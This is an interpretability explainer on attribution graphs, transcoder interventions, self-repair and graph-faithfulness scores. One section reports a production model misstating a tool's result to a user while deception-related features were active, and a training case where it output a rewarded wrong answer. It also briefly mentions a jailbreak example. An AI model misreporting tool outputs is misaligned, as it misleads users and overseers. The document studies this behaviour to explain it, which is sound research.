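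### The heuristics behind "greater than" in GPT-2

Some routes in a graph may be poorly suited to the task. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* returns to the GPT-2 prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the correct answer is a number above 11. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder and built a graph. For each of the ten most likely answers, they selected the 16 features with the strongest edges to it. They varied the starting year across about 100 prompts and calculated how much each feature promoted every possible answer.

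| What the feature promotes | Starting years for which it does so |
|---|---|
| Numbers above 12, especially above 60 | Nearly any |
| Numbers from about 10 to 30 | 6 to 14 |
| Numbers around 11 | 11 only |
| Small numbers, while suppressing larger ones | Below 27 |
| Even numbers | Odd years |
| Numbers ending in 2 | Mostly years ending in 1 |

Several of these heuristics are unreliable alone. The first would promote 62 even after 1790, and the fourth can promote numbers below 11. The fourth was still among the more influential features, ranking 14th of 137, possibly because GPT-2 learned to predict text, and the heuristic can help with that even when it is wrong for the researchers' task. In text, a war that began in 1711 is more likely to end in 1714 than in 1790. A feature that suppresses numbers below 12 and one that suppresses large numbers together favor a plausible range.

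The feature for even numbers is harder to justify. In ordinary text, it responds most strongly just before the second half of contrasting pairs such as "pros and cons". It may represent opposites in general and affect the year only as a side effect.

Goodfire selected features from a single prompt and picked the clearest ones by hand. The calculations also treated each feature in isolation, and the results sometimes didn't match the texts that activate it. For example, in ordinary text the feature in the first row responds before the largest year in a sequence, but in the calculations it hardly depends on the starting year. Goodfire suggests that combining results from many prompts might remove distracting features and give a cleaner circuit. The mechanism may therefore use fewer heuristics than appear in this graph.

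### Competing answers in later production models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, contains attribution graphs of a production model much newer than Haiku 3.5. The researchers built the graphs with weakly causal crosscoders, a type of network for finding features that is related to transcoders. In both cases the report describes, two answers compete.

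In the first, a tool returned 492 for a math problem whose correct answer was 491, and Opus told the user that the tool had returned 491. Because features related to deception were active, the researchers checked whether the model intended to mislead. The graph showed a weaker route from an "ends in 92" feature at the tool's result and a stronger one from an "ends in 91" feature at the user's question, where Opus had computed the answer before calling the tool.

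Anthropic concludes that the false report came from this earlier computation, not from an intention to deceive. However, deception features became active after Opus wrote the number, which suggests that the model then represented the statement as false. The graph explains why Opus wrote 491, but not how it represented the statement afterwards.

In the second case, which occurred during training, Opus repeatedly calculated that the area of a triangle was 24, but kept writing 48 and gave that as its final answer. The training data had the wrong answer for this problem, so training had rewarded 48. The researchers traced one "48" back to a "say 48" feature that was already active while Opus read the problem. This supports their view that the model had memorized the wrong answer, which then competed with its written calculation.

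Anthropic investigated both cases because the behavior was strange, and conflicting answers are a likely cause of strange behavior. The cases therefore show that competing routes also occur in a more capable model, but not how common they are. Two months later, in April 2026, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview did not list attribution graphs among its recurring methods. Anthropic relied instead on individual features, steering and a tool that describes activations in words. These methods can show what a model represents and how changing those representations affects behavior, but they don't map the routes between the two.

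## Testing pathways by changing features

The route from Dallas through Texas to Austin, like every route in an attribution graph, belongs to the local replacement model. To test whether the original model also uses this route, researchers change some of the original model's features and compare the effects with the graph's predictions. How much they learn depends on how they make the change, because some of the predictions come true almost automatically.

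### Constrained patching

The original model has no transcoder features, so nobody can switch one off directly. Researchers instead alter the MLP outputs by the amount that the feature's decoder vectors account for. Ameisen and colleagues call their procedure constrained patching:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. They choose a group of features, a multiplier for the features' activations, and a range of layers.
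3. They use the recorded values to calculate an altered MLP output for each layer in the range.
4. They run the model again and clamp the MLPs in the range to these altered outputs. After the last layer of the range, the MLPs respond normally. The attention patterns stay at their recorded values throughout.

For a group of features $S$ and a multiplier $M$, the altered output in step 3 is

$$\tilde{y}^{\ell} = y^{\ell} + (M - 1) \sum_{s \in S} a_s\, W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}$$

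With $M = 0$, the group's contribution disappears. With $M = -1$, the formula subtracts the contribution twice, which reverses it.

Adding the change at each layer during an ordinary run would be simpler than clamping, but it could count the same effect twice. Suppose a feature writes 1 to the output of MLP 2 and 1 to the output of MLP 3, and in the original model MLP 3 produces its 1 only in response to MLP 2. If researchers add 1 at both layers and let MLP 3 respond as usual, MLP 3 adds another 1, and the total is 3 instead of 2. Over many layers the excess could become large. Clamping prevents this because it stops the MLPs in the range from responding to their inputs.

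The drawback is that researchers have to choose where the range ends. Ending it early leaves out whatever the features write to later layers, while ending it late leaves few layers that can respond. In the acronym example, the "Analytics" features affect the answer mainly through "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG" features, which start at layer 13. When Ameisen and colleagues strongly inhibited the "Analytics" features, the effect on "DAG" was greatest if the range ended before those features, because a longer range clamps the layers through which the effect would have to pass.

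Iterative patching removes this restriction. After changing a feature, researchers recompute the features layer by layer through the range. This captures the knock-on effects inside the range, but it has two disadvantages as a test. First, errors build up as the features are repeatedly encoded and decoded. Second, the transcoder produces these knock-on effects, so they show how the replacement model responds, not how the original does. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prefer constrained patching for checking a graph.

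### Predictions that can fail

Suppose that in a graph, feature A excites feature B, B excites C, and C raises the logit of a word. If researchers inhibit A and B becomes weaker, this is weak evidence for the graph. When the layer range of the intervention ends at the layer where B reads the residual stream, B has to change as predicted, because A's decoder vectors reach B's encoder through the same fixed weights that gave the edge its value. Ameisen and colleagues say this effect comes "for free".

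The effects on C and on the word are the real test, since they depend on the original MLPs responding to the change as the transcoder's features would. Lindsey and colleagues describe two ways a prediction can fail beyond the end of the range: a direct effect may be real but too weak to show against mechanisms the graph missed, or an indirect effect may not exist in the original model. They consider changes in the model's output the most important evidence, because outputs are easy to interpret and no choice of range guarantees that they will change.

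Ameisen and colleagues ran such a test on the acronym prompt about the National Digital Analytics Group. When they multiplied the "Group" features by −1, the probability of "DAG" fell from 99% to 1%, and the most likely continuations became "ADA" (85%), "DAM" (4%) and "DAN" (3%). As the graph predicts, all three contain D and A but not G. The graph gives no reason to expect "ADA" in particular, though, so it predicts the kind of change better than the new answer.

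A test is more demanding if the graph also predicts where in the text a feature matters. Lindsey and colleagues had Haiku complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and it ended the second line with "rabbit". In the graph, features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active at the line break, before Haiku has written any of the second line. The researchers inhibited these features and injected a feature for "green", taken from another poem, at one token position at a time. The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break. This is good evidence that the model chooses a rhyme in advance, because an injection that only disrupted the model should have had some effect at other positions too.

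Connections to later features can also help predict which features will change an answer when steered. In a May 2026 update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers compared two features related to green. The first directly promotes almost only "green" tokens, but its connections to later features concern green as a hexadecimal color code. The second connects to color names in several languages and to a "say green" feature. The researchers reasoned that only the second could change the answer to a question about the color of grass, and that the first should matter for a question about green's hex value. Steering negatively on the first feature did change the hex answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

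Researchers' choices can also influence the results. Lindsey and colleagues labeled and grouped their features before measuring the effects of interventions, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results. The layer range was less strictly controlled. For the acronym, Ameisen and colleagues used whichever end of the range reduced the logit most for each group, so their chart shows the strongest effects rather than typical ones.

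### Contributing without being necessary

Removing any link in a single chain should change the answer, but removing one of several parallel pathways may change little because another is enough to produce it. Ameisen and colleagues therefore consider necessity too restrictive a criterion. A mechanism can be worth identifying even if the model would have given the same answer without it.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes such cases as logic gates. An AND gate needs both inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and an ADDER gate sums the two. Standard methods for finding circuits often detect OR gates only in part, so they can omit important mechanisms and give different circuits on different runs. The paper's remedy is to combine two kinds of intervention. Noising damages one component in an otherwise normal run. Denoising starts from a run on a damaged input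 and restores one component. If two routes are the inputs, the results should differ as follows:

| How the routes combine | Damage one route | Restore one route |
|---|---|---|
| AND | The effect disappears | The effect stays absent |
| OR | The effect remains | The effect returns |
| ADDER | Part of the effect disappears | Part of the effect returns |

Inhibiting features in a normal run resembles noising, so used alone it would miss an OR gate.

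Routes whose effects add can also look like either of the other gates if researchers record only the model's answer. Suppose two routes each add 3 to the logit of the right answer. If the strongest rival has a logit of 2, either route is enough and the pair looks like an OR gate. If the rival has a logit of 4, the model needs both routes and the pair looks like an AND gate. Removing one route lowers the right answer's logit by 3 in both cases, so the change in the logit is a better measure of a route's contribution than whether the answer changes.

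Another approach is to remove groups of features both separately and together. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* does this with three groups, which gives seven experiments: three that remove one group, three that remove two, and one that removes all three. If removing two groups together does much more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone, each was probably compensating for the loss of the other. If the combined damage equals that sum, the groups contribute independently.

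### Self-repair

After researchers remove a component from a model, later components may change what they compute and make up for some of the loss. This is called self-repair. It differs from an ordinary parallel pathway, which contributes the same amount whether or not the other pathway is intact.

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues studied self-repair in factual recall. They measured how much each layer directly contributed to the logit of the model's most likely next token. Then they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured every layer's contribution again. Another attention layer often compensated by contributing more. Replacing a layer's output affected only a few later layers.

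The compensation also occurred in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. This was surprising because dropout would be an obvious reason for a model to develop backups.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the research from whole layers to single attention heads, and from factual recall to the full range of text used in pretraining. For each head, the researchers selected the 2% of tokens on which it had the largest direct effect, and replaced its output there with its output on other text. They found self-repair in many later layers of several models, but it was imperfect and noisy, and the amount varied between heads.

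The size of the repair is the head's direct contribution to a logit minus the drop in that logit when the head is removed. If a head directly adds 2 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by 1.2, later components have made up 0.8.

A repair of this size can also occur without a backup, when neurons stop cancelling the head's output. McGrath and colleagues also found that late MLP layers lower the logit of the most likely token. According to *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, a small set of "erasure neurons" is responsible for much of this kind of cancellation. In the example, such neurons might normally respond to the head's contribution of 2 by subtracting 0.8. Without the head, they would stop subtracting, so the logit would fall by only 1.2 even though no second route had taken over the head's work.

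Normalization can have a similar effect. When researchers remove a large contribution, the residual stream usually becomes smaller. The model then divides it by a smaller number, which makes the remaining contributions larger.

Constrained patching blocks some forms of self-repair. The MLPs in the range cannot respond, and attention heads cannot attend to different positions, so the measured effect may be larger than if the rest of the model could react freely. The method is therefore more useful for measuring what a path contributes than for predicting what the model would do without it. In the jailbreak example, inhibiting the "new sentence" features led to a refusal only while the attention patterns were frozen.

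Self-repair can also activate features that were inactive on the original prompt. Ameisen and colleagues mention such self-repair as one reason an intervention might have less effect than the graph predicts. But in the experiments on facts that change over time, weakening one route did not strengthen the other.

### Why setting features to zero was often not enough

To change a model's answer, Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values, because setting them to zero had too little effect. When they injected features from another prompt, they often had to use activations well above the features' typical values.

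A simple calculation shows what this implies. Let $p$ be the contribution of the selected features to the answer's logit, $r$ the contribution of everything else, and $c$ the logit of the strongest rival. If the effects add and the rival's logit stays the same, the model keeps its answer as long as

$$r + Mp > c$$

When $M = 0$, the logit is $r$. If the answer stays the same, $r$ is greater than $c$, so the rest of the model was enough to produce it. For example, if $p = 2$, $r = 5$ and $c = 3$, setting the features to zero lowers the logit from 7 to 5, and the answer doesn't change. The answer changes only when $M$ falls below −1.

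As in the Dallas example, the remaining support $r$ may come from error nodes or ungrouped features as well as from a parallel pathway. Some may also come from the selected features, because constrained patching does not change their output to layers after the range. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their interventions capture the mechanisms incompletely, even when the features play the role the graph suggests. Needing a large multiplier is therefore evidence of missing support, but not specifically of a second pathway.

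Group size also matters, because the same multiplier can be a much larger intervention for one group than for another. In the acronym graph, the "say D_" group has six features, while the "say _A" group has one, which acts on the answer mainly through the "say DA" group. Multiplying "say _A" by −1 had only a minor effect on the answer, but multiplying it by −5 had a clear effect.

Large negative multipliers also make the results harder to interpret. A transcoder feature's activation is never negative in normal use, so a multiplier of −5 puts the model in a state it may never reach on ordinary text. A large enough disturbance might change the model's answer no matter which features the researchers picked.

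A control can test for this. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* compares each labeled group with a random set of the same number of features, drawn from outside all the labeled groups and spread across the layers in the same way. If the random set changes the answer as often as the labeled group does, the change is not evidence for the label. Small changes in how researchers ablate components can also strongly affect common measures of a circuit's faithfulness, according to work by Miller and colleagues that Ameisen and colleagues cite.

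### How well graphs predict the effects in general

Case studies test a few paths that researchers have selected, but Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader tests on 18L. Besides measuring effects on the output, they checked how well a graph predicts the effect of one feature on another. They ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, applying each ablation from the feature's own layer to two layers later, and measured the relative change in the features downstream. The correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72.

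This is a Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings. It would be 1 if the pairs with more influence in the graph always showed larger effects, even if every effect were ten times too large or too small. The researchers also ignored signs, so the correlation does not show whether the graph correctly predicts which features excite others and which inhibit them. Some pairs were also easy cases, because direct effects inside the range are nearly automatic. Even so, few pairs had a large influence in the graph and no measured effect, or the reverse. A graph is therefore a fairly good guide to which features are worth testing.

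The result seems to extend beyond language models and cross-layer transcoders. *DifFRACT* (2026) describes a similar test using per-layer transcoders on FLUX.1 [schnell], an image-generation model. The researchers removed single features in the original model and compared the effects with the influence in the graph. They judged the agreement comparable to that reported by Ameisen and colleagues, although the two tests were not identical. Both groups used correlations and did not expect the sizes of the effects to match those in the graph.

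A stricter test compares the full response of the two models. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change in 18L and in its local replacement model, with the attention patterns frozen in both. In some runs they changed an earlier feature, and in others they added a feature's encoder vector or a random direction to the residual stream. At each later layer, they subtracted the normal activations from the changed ones. This gives one vector for the original model's response, $\delta_o$, and another for the replacement's, $\delta_r$. Two numbers describe how well they match:

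$$\cos\theta = \frac{\delta_o \cdot \delta_r}{\lVert\delta_o\rVert\, \lVert\delta_r\rVert}, \qquad \text{normalized error} = \frac{\lVert\delta_r - \delta_o\rVert^2}{\lVert\delta_o\rVert^2}$$

The first measure, cosine similarity, compares only the directions and is 1 when they are the same. The second also depends on size. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for a model that predicts no response.

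One layer after the change, the cosine similarity averaged about 0.8 and the normalized error about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 are 37 degrees apart and have a normalized error of exactly 0.4. We would therefore expect these averages if the replacement model got the size of the response about right and most of the error came from its direction. For the largest CLT, the similarity after one layer ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8, depending on the kind of change and the layer.

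The match becomes much worse over several layers. Errors in direction grow gradually, but errors in size can become extremely large. Ameisen and colleagues suspect frozen normalization is the cause. The original model rescales its residual stream after a change, but the local replacement model keeps using the normalization denominators from before the change.

Larger CLTs did not solve this problem. They reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately, but their responses to changes were slightly less faithful in direction and clearly worse in size. Per-layer transcoders gave similar directions and had lower normalized error after one layer, but the error of the largest ones grew slightly faster over the following layers.

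These results seem hard to reconcile with the many successful interventions in the case studies, some of which depend on effects many layers later. A likely explanation is that the case studies apply a weaker test. Researchers usually change a whole group of features, choose the layer range with the strongest effect, and check whether other groups and the output move in the expected direction. A graph can pass this test even if it predicts the sizes of the effects badly. Ameisen and colleagues call this validation very coarse. They write that ideally one could accurately predict how changing any feature at any layer affects any other feature.

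## Error nodes and the scores that measure them

When researchers suppress a pathway and the answer doesn't change, the remaining support may come from another pathway or from error nodes. In some graphs, more than half of the influence on the answer starts at error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores, completeness and replacement, to measure how much of a graph's influence comes from error nodes.

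### What an error node contains

An error node holds the true MLP output minus the transcoder's reconstruction at one layer and token position. 18L has an MLP in every layer except the first, 17 in total, so a ten-token prompt can have 170 error nodes.

Researchers can calculate exactly how much an error node adds to any later feature, but they can't tell what the node represents or what produced it. Hanna and colleagues warn that a graph may miss important mechanisms when much of its influence starts at error nodes.

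The size of an error is a poor guide to its effect on later features. For example, if an MLP outputs just two numbers, (2, 1), and the transcoder reconstructs them as (1.8, 0.4), the error is (0.2, 0.6), and its squared length is only 8% of the output's. The error node then supplies 10% of this MLP's contribution to a later feature that reads only the first number, but 60% of its contribution to one that reads only the second. A transcoder with a low average error can therefore leave an important feature mostly unexplained.

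### Why the exact match proves so little

Adding the errors back makes the local replacement model agree with the original at every layer. At the first MLP, the transcoder receives the same input as in the recorded run, so its reconstruction plus the recorded error equals the true output. The next layer then starts from the correct residual stream, and the same argument applies at each layer up to the logits. This agreement holds for any transcoder, even one that reconstructs nothing, so researchers have to judge a graph by where its influence comes from.

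### From edges to influence

Both scores use the influence calculation from pruning, in which the matrix $M$ holds each edge's share of its target's input, ignoring signs. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and the influence matrix $B$ adds up the paths of every length:

$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

Each entry of $M^2$ is the total strength of the two-edge paths between two nodes, $M^3$ covers the three-edge paths, and so on. The sum ends because edges only run forward through the model, so paths have a maximum length and all powers of $M$ beyond that length are zero. Multiplying $I + M + M^2 + \dots$ by $I - M$ then cancels every term except $I$, which gives the formula on the right.

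Each node's influence, $b_i$, is the sum of its entries in the output tokens' rows of $B$, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. This formula gives output nodes no influence because nothing comes after them, so they need a separate rule. When Ameisen and colleagues weight edges for pruning, they set each output node's influence to its probability. The completeness score needs the same rule, or it would leave out errors that feed the output directly.

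### The two scores

Ameisen and colleagues define the completeness score as the fraction of input edges that come from features or tokens rather than from error nodes, weighted by the influence of the node receiving them. The replacement score is the fraction of paths, weighted by strength, that run from the prompt's tokens to the output through features, without starting at an error node. In symbols,

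$$C = \frac{\sum_t b_t\,(1 - \varepsilon_t)}{\sum_t b_t}, \qquad R = \frac{\sum_{\text{tokens}} b_i}{\sum_{\text{tokens}} b_i + \sum_{\text{errors}} b_i}$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is the share of node $t$'s input that comes from error nodes, and $t$ runs over features and outputs.

Suppose a graph has one token, one error node, one feature and one output. The feature gets 3 units from the token and 1 from the error node. The output gets 4 units from the feature and 1 directly from the error node. The feature's input is then 75% token and 25% error, and the output's input is 80% feature and 20% error. There are three paths:

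| Path | Strength |
|---|---|
| Token → feature → output | 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60 |
| Error → feature → output | 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20 |
| Error → output | 0.20 |

Only the path in the top row starts at the token, so the replacement score is 0.60.

For completeness, the output has a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 0.80, its influence on the output. The output gets 80% of its input from non-error nodes and the feature gets 75%, so

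$$C = \frac{1 \times 0.80 + 0.80 \times 0.75}{1 + 0.80} = \frac{1.40}{1.80} \approx 0.78$$

This calculation counts only nodes that have inputs, which fits the definition's reference to input edges. A program could instead subtract the error share from 1 for every node in the graph, which would count tokens and error nodes as fully explained because no error feeds into them. Completeness in the example would then rise to 2.40/2.80, or 0.86, partly because of the error node. The package page for circuit-tracer, by Hanna and colleagues, does not specify which convention the library follows. Completeness scores from different programs may therefore not be comparable, though the replacement score doesn't have this problem.

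### Why completeness is more lenient

Suppose a chain has five edges, the earliest from an error node and the rest from features. The replacement score is 0 because the chain never reaches the prompt, while completeness is 0.80 because four of the five inputs are explained. Ameisen and colleagues describe completeness as giving more "partial credit".

The definitions imply an exact relation between the scores. If $\bar{n}$ is the average number of edges in a path, weighted by strength, and only nodes with inputs count, then

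$$1 - C = \frac{1 - R}{\bar{n}}$$

In the worked example, the average path has 0.60 × 2 + 0.20 × 2 + 0.20 × 1 = 1.8 edges, so completeness falls short of 1 by 0.40/1.8 ≈ 0.22. Completeness measures how often a single step on a path traced back from the output avoids an error node, while replacement measures how often the whole path does. Since every path has at least one edge, completeness is never lower than replacement.

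The replacement score is better for judging whether a graph traces an answer back to the prompt. The completeness score is more relevant if a researcher only wants to know what feeds a few important features, but it is an average, so it can be high even when a feature is badly explained.

### Reconstruction and matching

Ameisen and colleagues also measured the transcoders themselves. For their largest CLTs, they report these averages:

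| Model | Features in the CLT | Active per token (L0) | Normalized reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18L | 10 million | 88 | about 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

Haiku's CLT had three times as many features as 18L's and used more of them at once, but its error was still nearly twice as large. If the percentages measure squared error, as the training loss does, the error vector is about a third as long as the MLP output in 18L and nearly half as long in Haiku.

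These figures only make sense together with L0, because allowing more features to be active would reduce the error but make the graphs harder to read. In the extreme case, a graph of all the model's neurons would need no error nodes and get a perfect score, but most of its nodes would be hard to interpret.

In a harder test, the replacement model without added errors matched 18L's most likely next token on only 50% of prompts. The prompts were short passages of ordinary text, such as film dialogue that ends with "Goodbye. Good", where the next word is "luck". The test left out tokens that 18L predicted easily, so the match rate would probably be higher on unfiltered text.

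Ameisen and colleagues call this a "hard" evaluation because one mistake anywhere in the network can ruin the result. The CLT was also never trained on inputs distorted by its own errors.

### Scores for graphs of 18L

The graph scores are a less strict test because they count the parts of a computation that the features explain. Ameisen and colleagues averaged both scores for 18L's unpruned graphs over 260 prompts. Replacing per-layer transcoders with cross-layer ones improved the scores most, while adding more features gave diminishing gains.

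They also give both scores for one example. The prompt is apparently "Examiner interviews are available via", which continues with "telephone". The last column below follows from the relation between the scores:

| Transcoders for 18L (10 million features) | Completeness | Replacement | Implied average path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 | about 2.0 edges |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | about 2.9 edges |

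Completeness is almost the same in both graphs, with error nodes supplying about a fifth of the input at a typical step. The per-layer graph has a much lower replacement score mainly because its paths are longer, which gives them more chances to end at an error node.

Path lengths measured on another prompt fit this explanation. For "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average path from the prompt to the answer had 2.3 edges with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. The per-layer graph included a path of length 7 made entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT had merged into features in layer 1.

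A CLT can therefore raise the replacement score by shortening paths, without explaining any single step much better. This is a real advantage if the original model only amplifies the same information from layer to layer. If the skipped steps do more than that, the higher score makes the CLT look better than it is.

The telephone scores also make it almost certain that Anthropic counted only nodes with inputs when computing completeness, as in the calculation that gave 0.78. If tokens and error nodes had counted as fully explained, scores of 0.80 and 0.61 would imply an average path of only about one edge. Nearly all influence would then reach the output without passing through any feature, which is implausible for a CLT graph.

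### Comparing scores across models

Scores from other models and transcoders can be higher, but they are difficult to compare. Draye and colleagues report a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95 for their CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. One GPT-2 graph, for the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is', had a replacement score of 0.77. These CLTs failed to explain about 20–30% of the variance in what they reconstructed, which appears to be worse than the 18L transcoder's error of 11.5%. A transcoder's reconstruction error therefore doesn't reliably predict the scores of its graphs. The higher scores could be due to the choice of prompts, the number of active features, or the way the programs calculate the scores.

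*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) applies both scores to graphs whose features describe whole turns of a conversation. Across 300 conversations with two, four or six turns, both scores rose with length, so a higher score on a longer conversation is weak evidence that the method explains it better. One proposed explanation for the rise is that longer conversations spread the computation over more features, but nobody has tested it.

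### How pruning lowers completeness

When researchers score a pruned graph, the nodes they removed count as errors. Ameisen and colleagues show the effect on a second acronym prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which continues with "SG":

| Share of influence kept when pruning nodes | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
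| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting a graph from 236 nodes to 137 lowers the score by only 0.04, while cutting it from 55 to 27 lowers the score by 0.12. Graphs small enough to read easily are therefore much less complete than the graphs they come from.

Some of the missing 30% at the default setting is the transcoder's error, which researchers can't interpret at any setting. The rest comes from features that they can restore by pruning less. A low score for a pruned graph therefore doesn't show that the transcoder failed.

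Long prompts can have a similar problem even before pruning. To save computation, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes trace back only from the most influential nodes and stop at a set number. While the graph is growing, features they haven't yet traced count as errors, although further tracing might explain them.

### Are there scores for the addition and Dallas graphs?

Ameisen and colleagues give neither score for Haiku's graph of 36+59, and nobody seems to have published one for its Dallas graph either. They deliberately don't score the simplified diagrams because these often omit necessary but "boring" features, which would make a low score hard to interpret.

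We know that the size and last-digit routes exist in Haiku's addition graph and that interventions on them have mostly the expected effects, but we don't know what share of the influence on "95" they account for. The same is true of the Texas route and the direct route to "Austin". We can't infer these shares from the reconstruction error of 21.7% because it is an average over many texts, and a transcoder may do much better or worse on a particular sum or fact.

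The closest available figures are for the Dallas question in Gemma-2-2B. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, started from a graph with 1,182 features and compared two ways of simplifying it:

| Groups in the Gemma-2-2B graph | Features kept | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight supernodes, grouped automatically | 458 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
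| Five supernodes, grouped by people | 21 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Both scores count features outside the supernodes as unexplained. The replacement score of 0.30 leaves 70% unexplained, and much of that may come from ungrouped features rather than error nodes.

The smaller set of features was still enough to control the answer in most cases. Birardi and Paulo took prompts about cities in the other 49 states and tried to change each answer to "Austin" by swapping in the features for Dallas, Texas and Austin. At least one combination of feature groups worked for 40 states with the automatic method and for 38 with the human labels. Swapping in random features never worked. A group of features can therefore be used to change an answer even when it accounts for less than a third of the influence.

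### What absolute values and normalization hide

The scores use the absolute value of each edge, so they don't account for effects that cancel. Suppose two features contribute +5 and −5 to a target and an error node contributes +1. The features cancel, so the target's net input comes entirely from the error node. But the error node's share is 1/11, so the target counts as 91% explained. If two error nodes contribute +5 and −5 and a feature contributes +1, the target counts as 9% explained, even though the errors have no net effect.

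Ameisen and colleagues note that features often influence one another by several paths of different lengths or even different signs. In "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", for example, the features for 4+5 both promote the wrong answer, 9, and help produce the right one, 27. The influence calculation adds the strengths of such paths as if they all worked in the same direction. A replacement score of 0.61 therefore doesn't mean that features explain 61% of the answer's logit, nor does it show whether the error nodes support or oppose the answer.

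The graph may make the error look smaller than it is because it puts all the error at one layer and position into a single node. Opposing parts of that error cancel before the calculation takes the absolute value. If one part would add 6 to a later feature and another would subtract 4, the error node counts as 2, while two separate features with the same effects would count as 10.

Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative to taking absolute values. In the example with contributions of +5, −5 and +1, this raises the error node's share from 1/11 to 1/6. The share still doesn't show that the two features cancel, and inhibition is left out of the calculation.

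Normalization hides the total size of a node's input. A feature with inputs of 3 and 1 gets the same shares as one with inputs of 300 and 100, although the second may have a much greater effect on later nodes. Normalization also hides how close a feature is to its threshold. If other features contribute 9 and an error node contributes 1, the feature counts as 90% explained, but if its threshold is 9.5, it would be inactive without the error node.

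Ameisen and colleagues use the scores to compare transcoders and to find prompts on which the method performs badly. They don't treat the scores as fundamental quantities to optimize.

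## What the unexplained error contains and how far it has been reduced

On some prompts, error nodes make the graph almost useless. Ameisen and colleagues describe a user who disguises a request for a password-searching office macro by mixing up capitals and putting letters out of order. The model still refuses. Features related to refusal are active at the start of its reply, but almost all the nodes at the scrambled tokens are error nodes. Every path traced back from the refusal soon stops at one of them, so the graph can't show which part of the request the model recognized as harmful.

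The problem extends beyond strange prompts. In their joint review with other laboratories, Lindsey and colleagues write that many graphs contain too many error nodes for researchers to trace the important circuits.

Researchers often call the unexplained part "dark matter", but Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the term covers several quantities: the reconstruction error, the share of influence that starts at error nodes, and the share of prompts that give no satisfying insight. Nobody has found a way to convert one into another.

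### Why transcoders leave an error

Ameisen and colleagues attribute the unexplained error partly to the limited size of their dictionaries, the sets of features that transcoders learn. Even 30 million features are too few to cover every concept a model might know. Rare concepts are the most likely to be missing, because a rarely active feature does little to reduce the average training loss.

Unusual inputs also cause unexplained error. A transcoder learns to imitate an MLP on ordinary text and may imitate it badly on other inputs, even when the model handles them well. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this happened with the scrambled request.

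Some of what a model computes may also be a poor fit for sparse features. If an MLP's output has a dense component, with small contributions in many directions on every token, the sparsity penalty favors leaving that component out. Curved structures, like the circles that represent numbers, cause a milder problem because a transcoder with more features can divide them into shorter arcs. Shi and colleagues therefore note that curvature alone doesn't prove that some error must always remain.

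Larger dictionaries should reduce the error from missing concepts, and more varied training text should reduce the error from unusual inputs, but neither would do much about a dense component. Gao and colleagues found an early sign of such a component in sparse autoencoders, where the error seemed to approach a constant above zero as the dictionaries grew. On random data with no sparse structure, the error fell much more slowly than on GPT-2's activations, so a noise-like component in a real model could plausibly produce this constant.

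### How predictable the errors are

Most of what we know about the content of these errors comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which reconstruct a model's activations instead of an MLP's computation. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how well they could predict an SAE's error from the activation it was trying to reconstruct. They used open SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and about 247,000 activations from 300 passages of text. They fitted a matrix $B$ on 150,000 of these activations and tested it on the rest. This divides the error into two parts:

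$$x - \text{SAE}(x) = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear error}} + \text{nonlinear error}$$

Dividing SAE error into linear and nonlinear parts is useful because missing features should mostly produce linear error. If an SAE has no feature for some direction, its reconstruction lacks the activation's component in that direction, which a matrix can calculate from the activation. If the SAE has the right feature but wrongly leaves it inactive, the error depends on a threshold, so a matrix can't predict it as well.

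The linear prediction explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. Shi and colleagues note that this figure is an average over the error's coordinates, so it isn't exactly a share of the total variance. A similar prediction of the error's squared length explained 70% to 95% of the variance, so the size of an SAE's error is easier to predict than its content.

The reconstructions were about 10% too small, which a matrix can easily correct, but this doesn't fully explain the linear part of the error. Such a correction would point in the same direction as the activation, and the cosine similarity between the linear part and the activation was only about 0.5.

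Larger SAEs had less linear error, as one would expect if they had learned some of the missing features. In the middle layers, however, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant when the number of active features was fixed. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the share of variance that an SAE with $d$ features left unexplained was approximately

$$0.186 + 2.708\, d^{-0.317}$$

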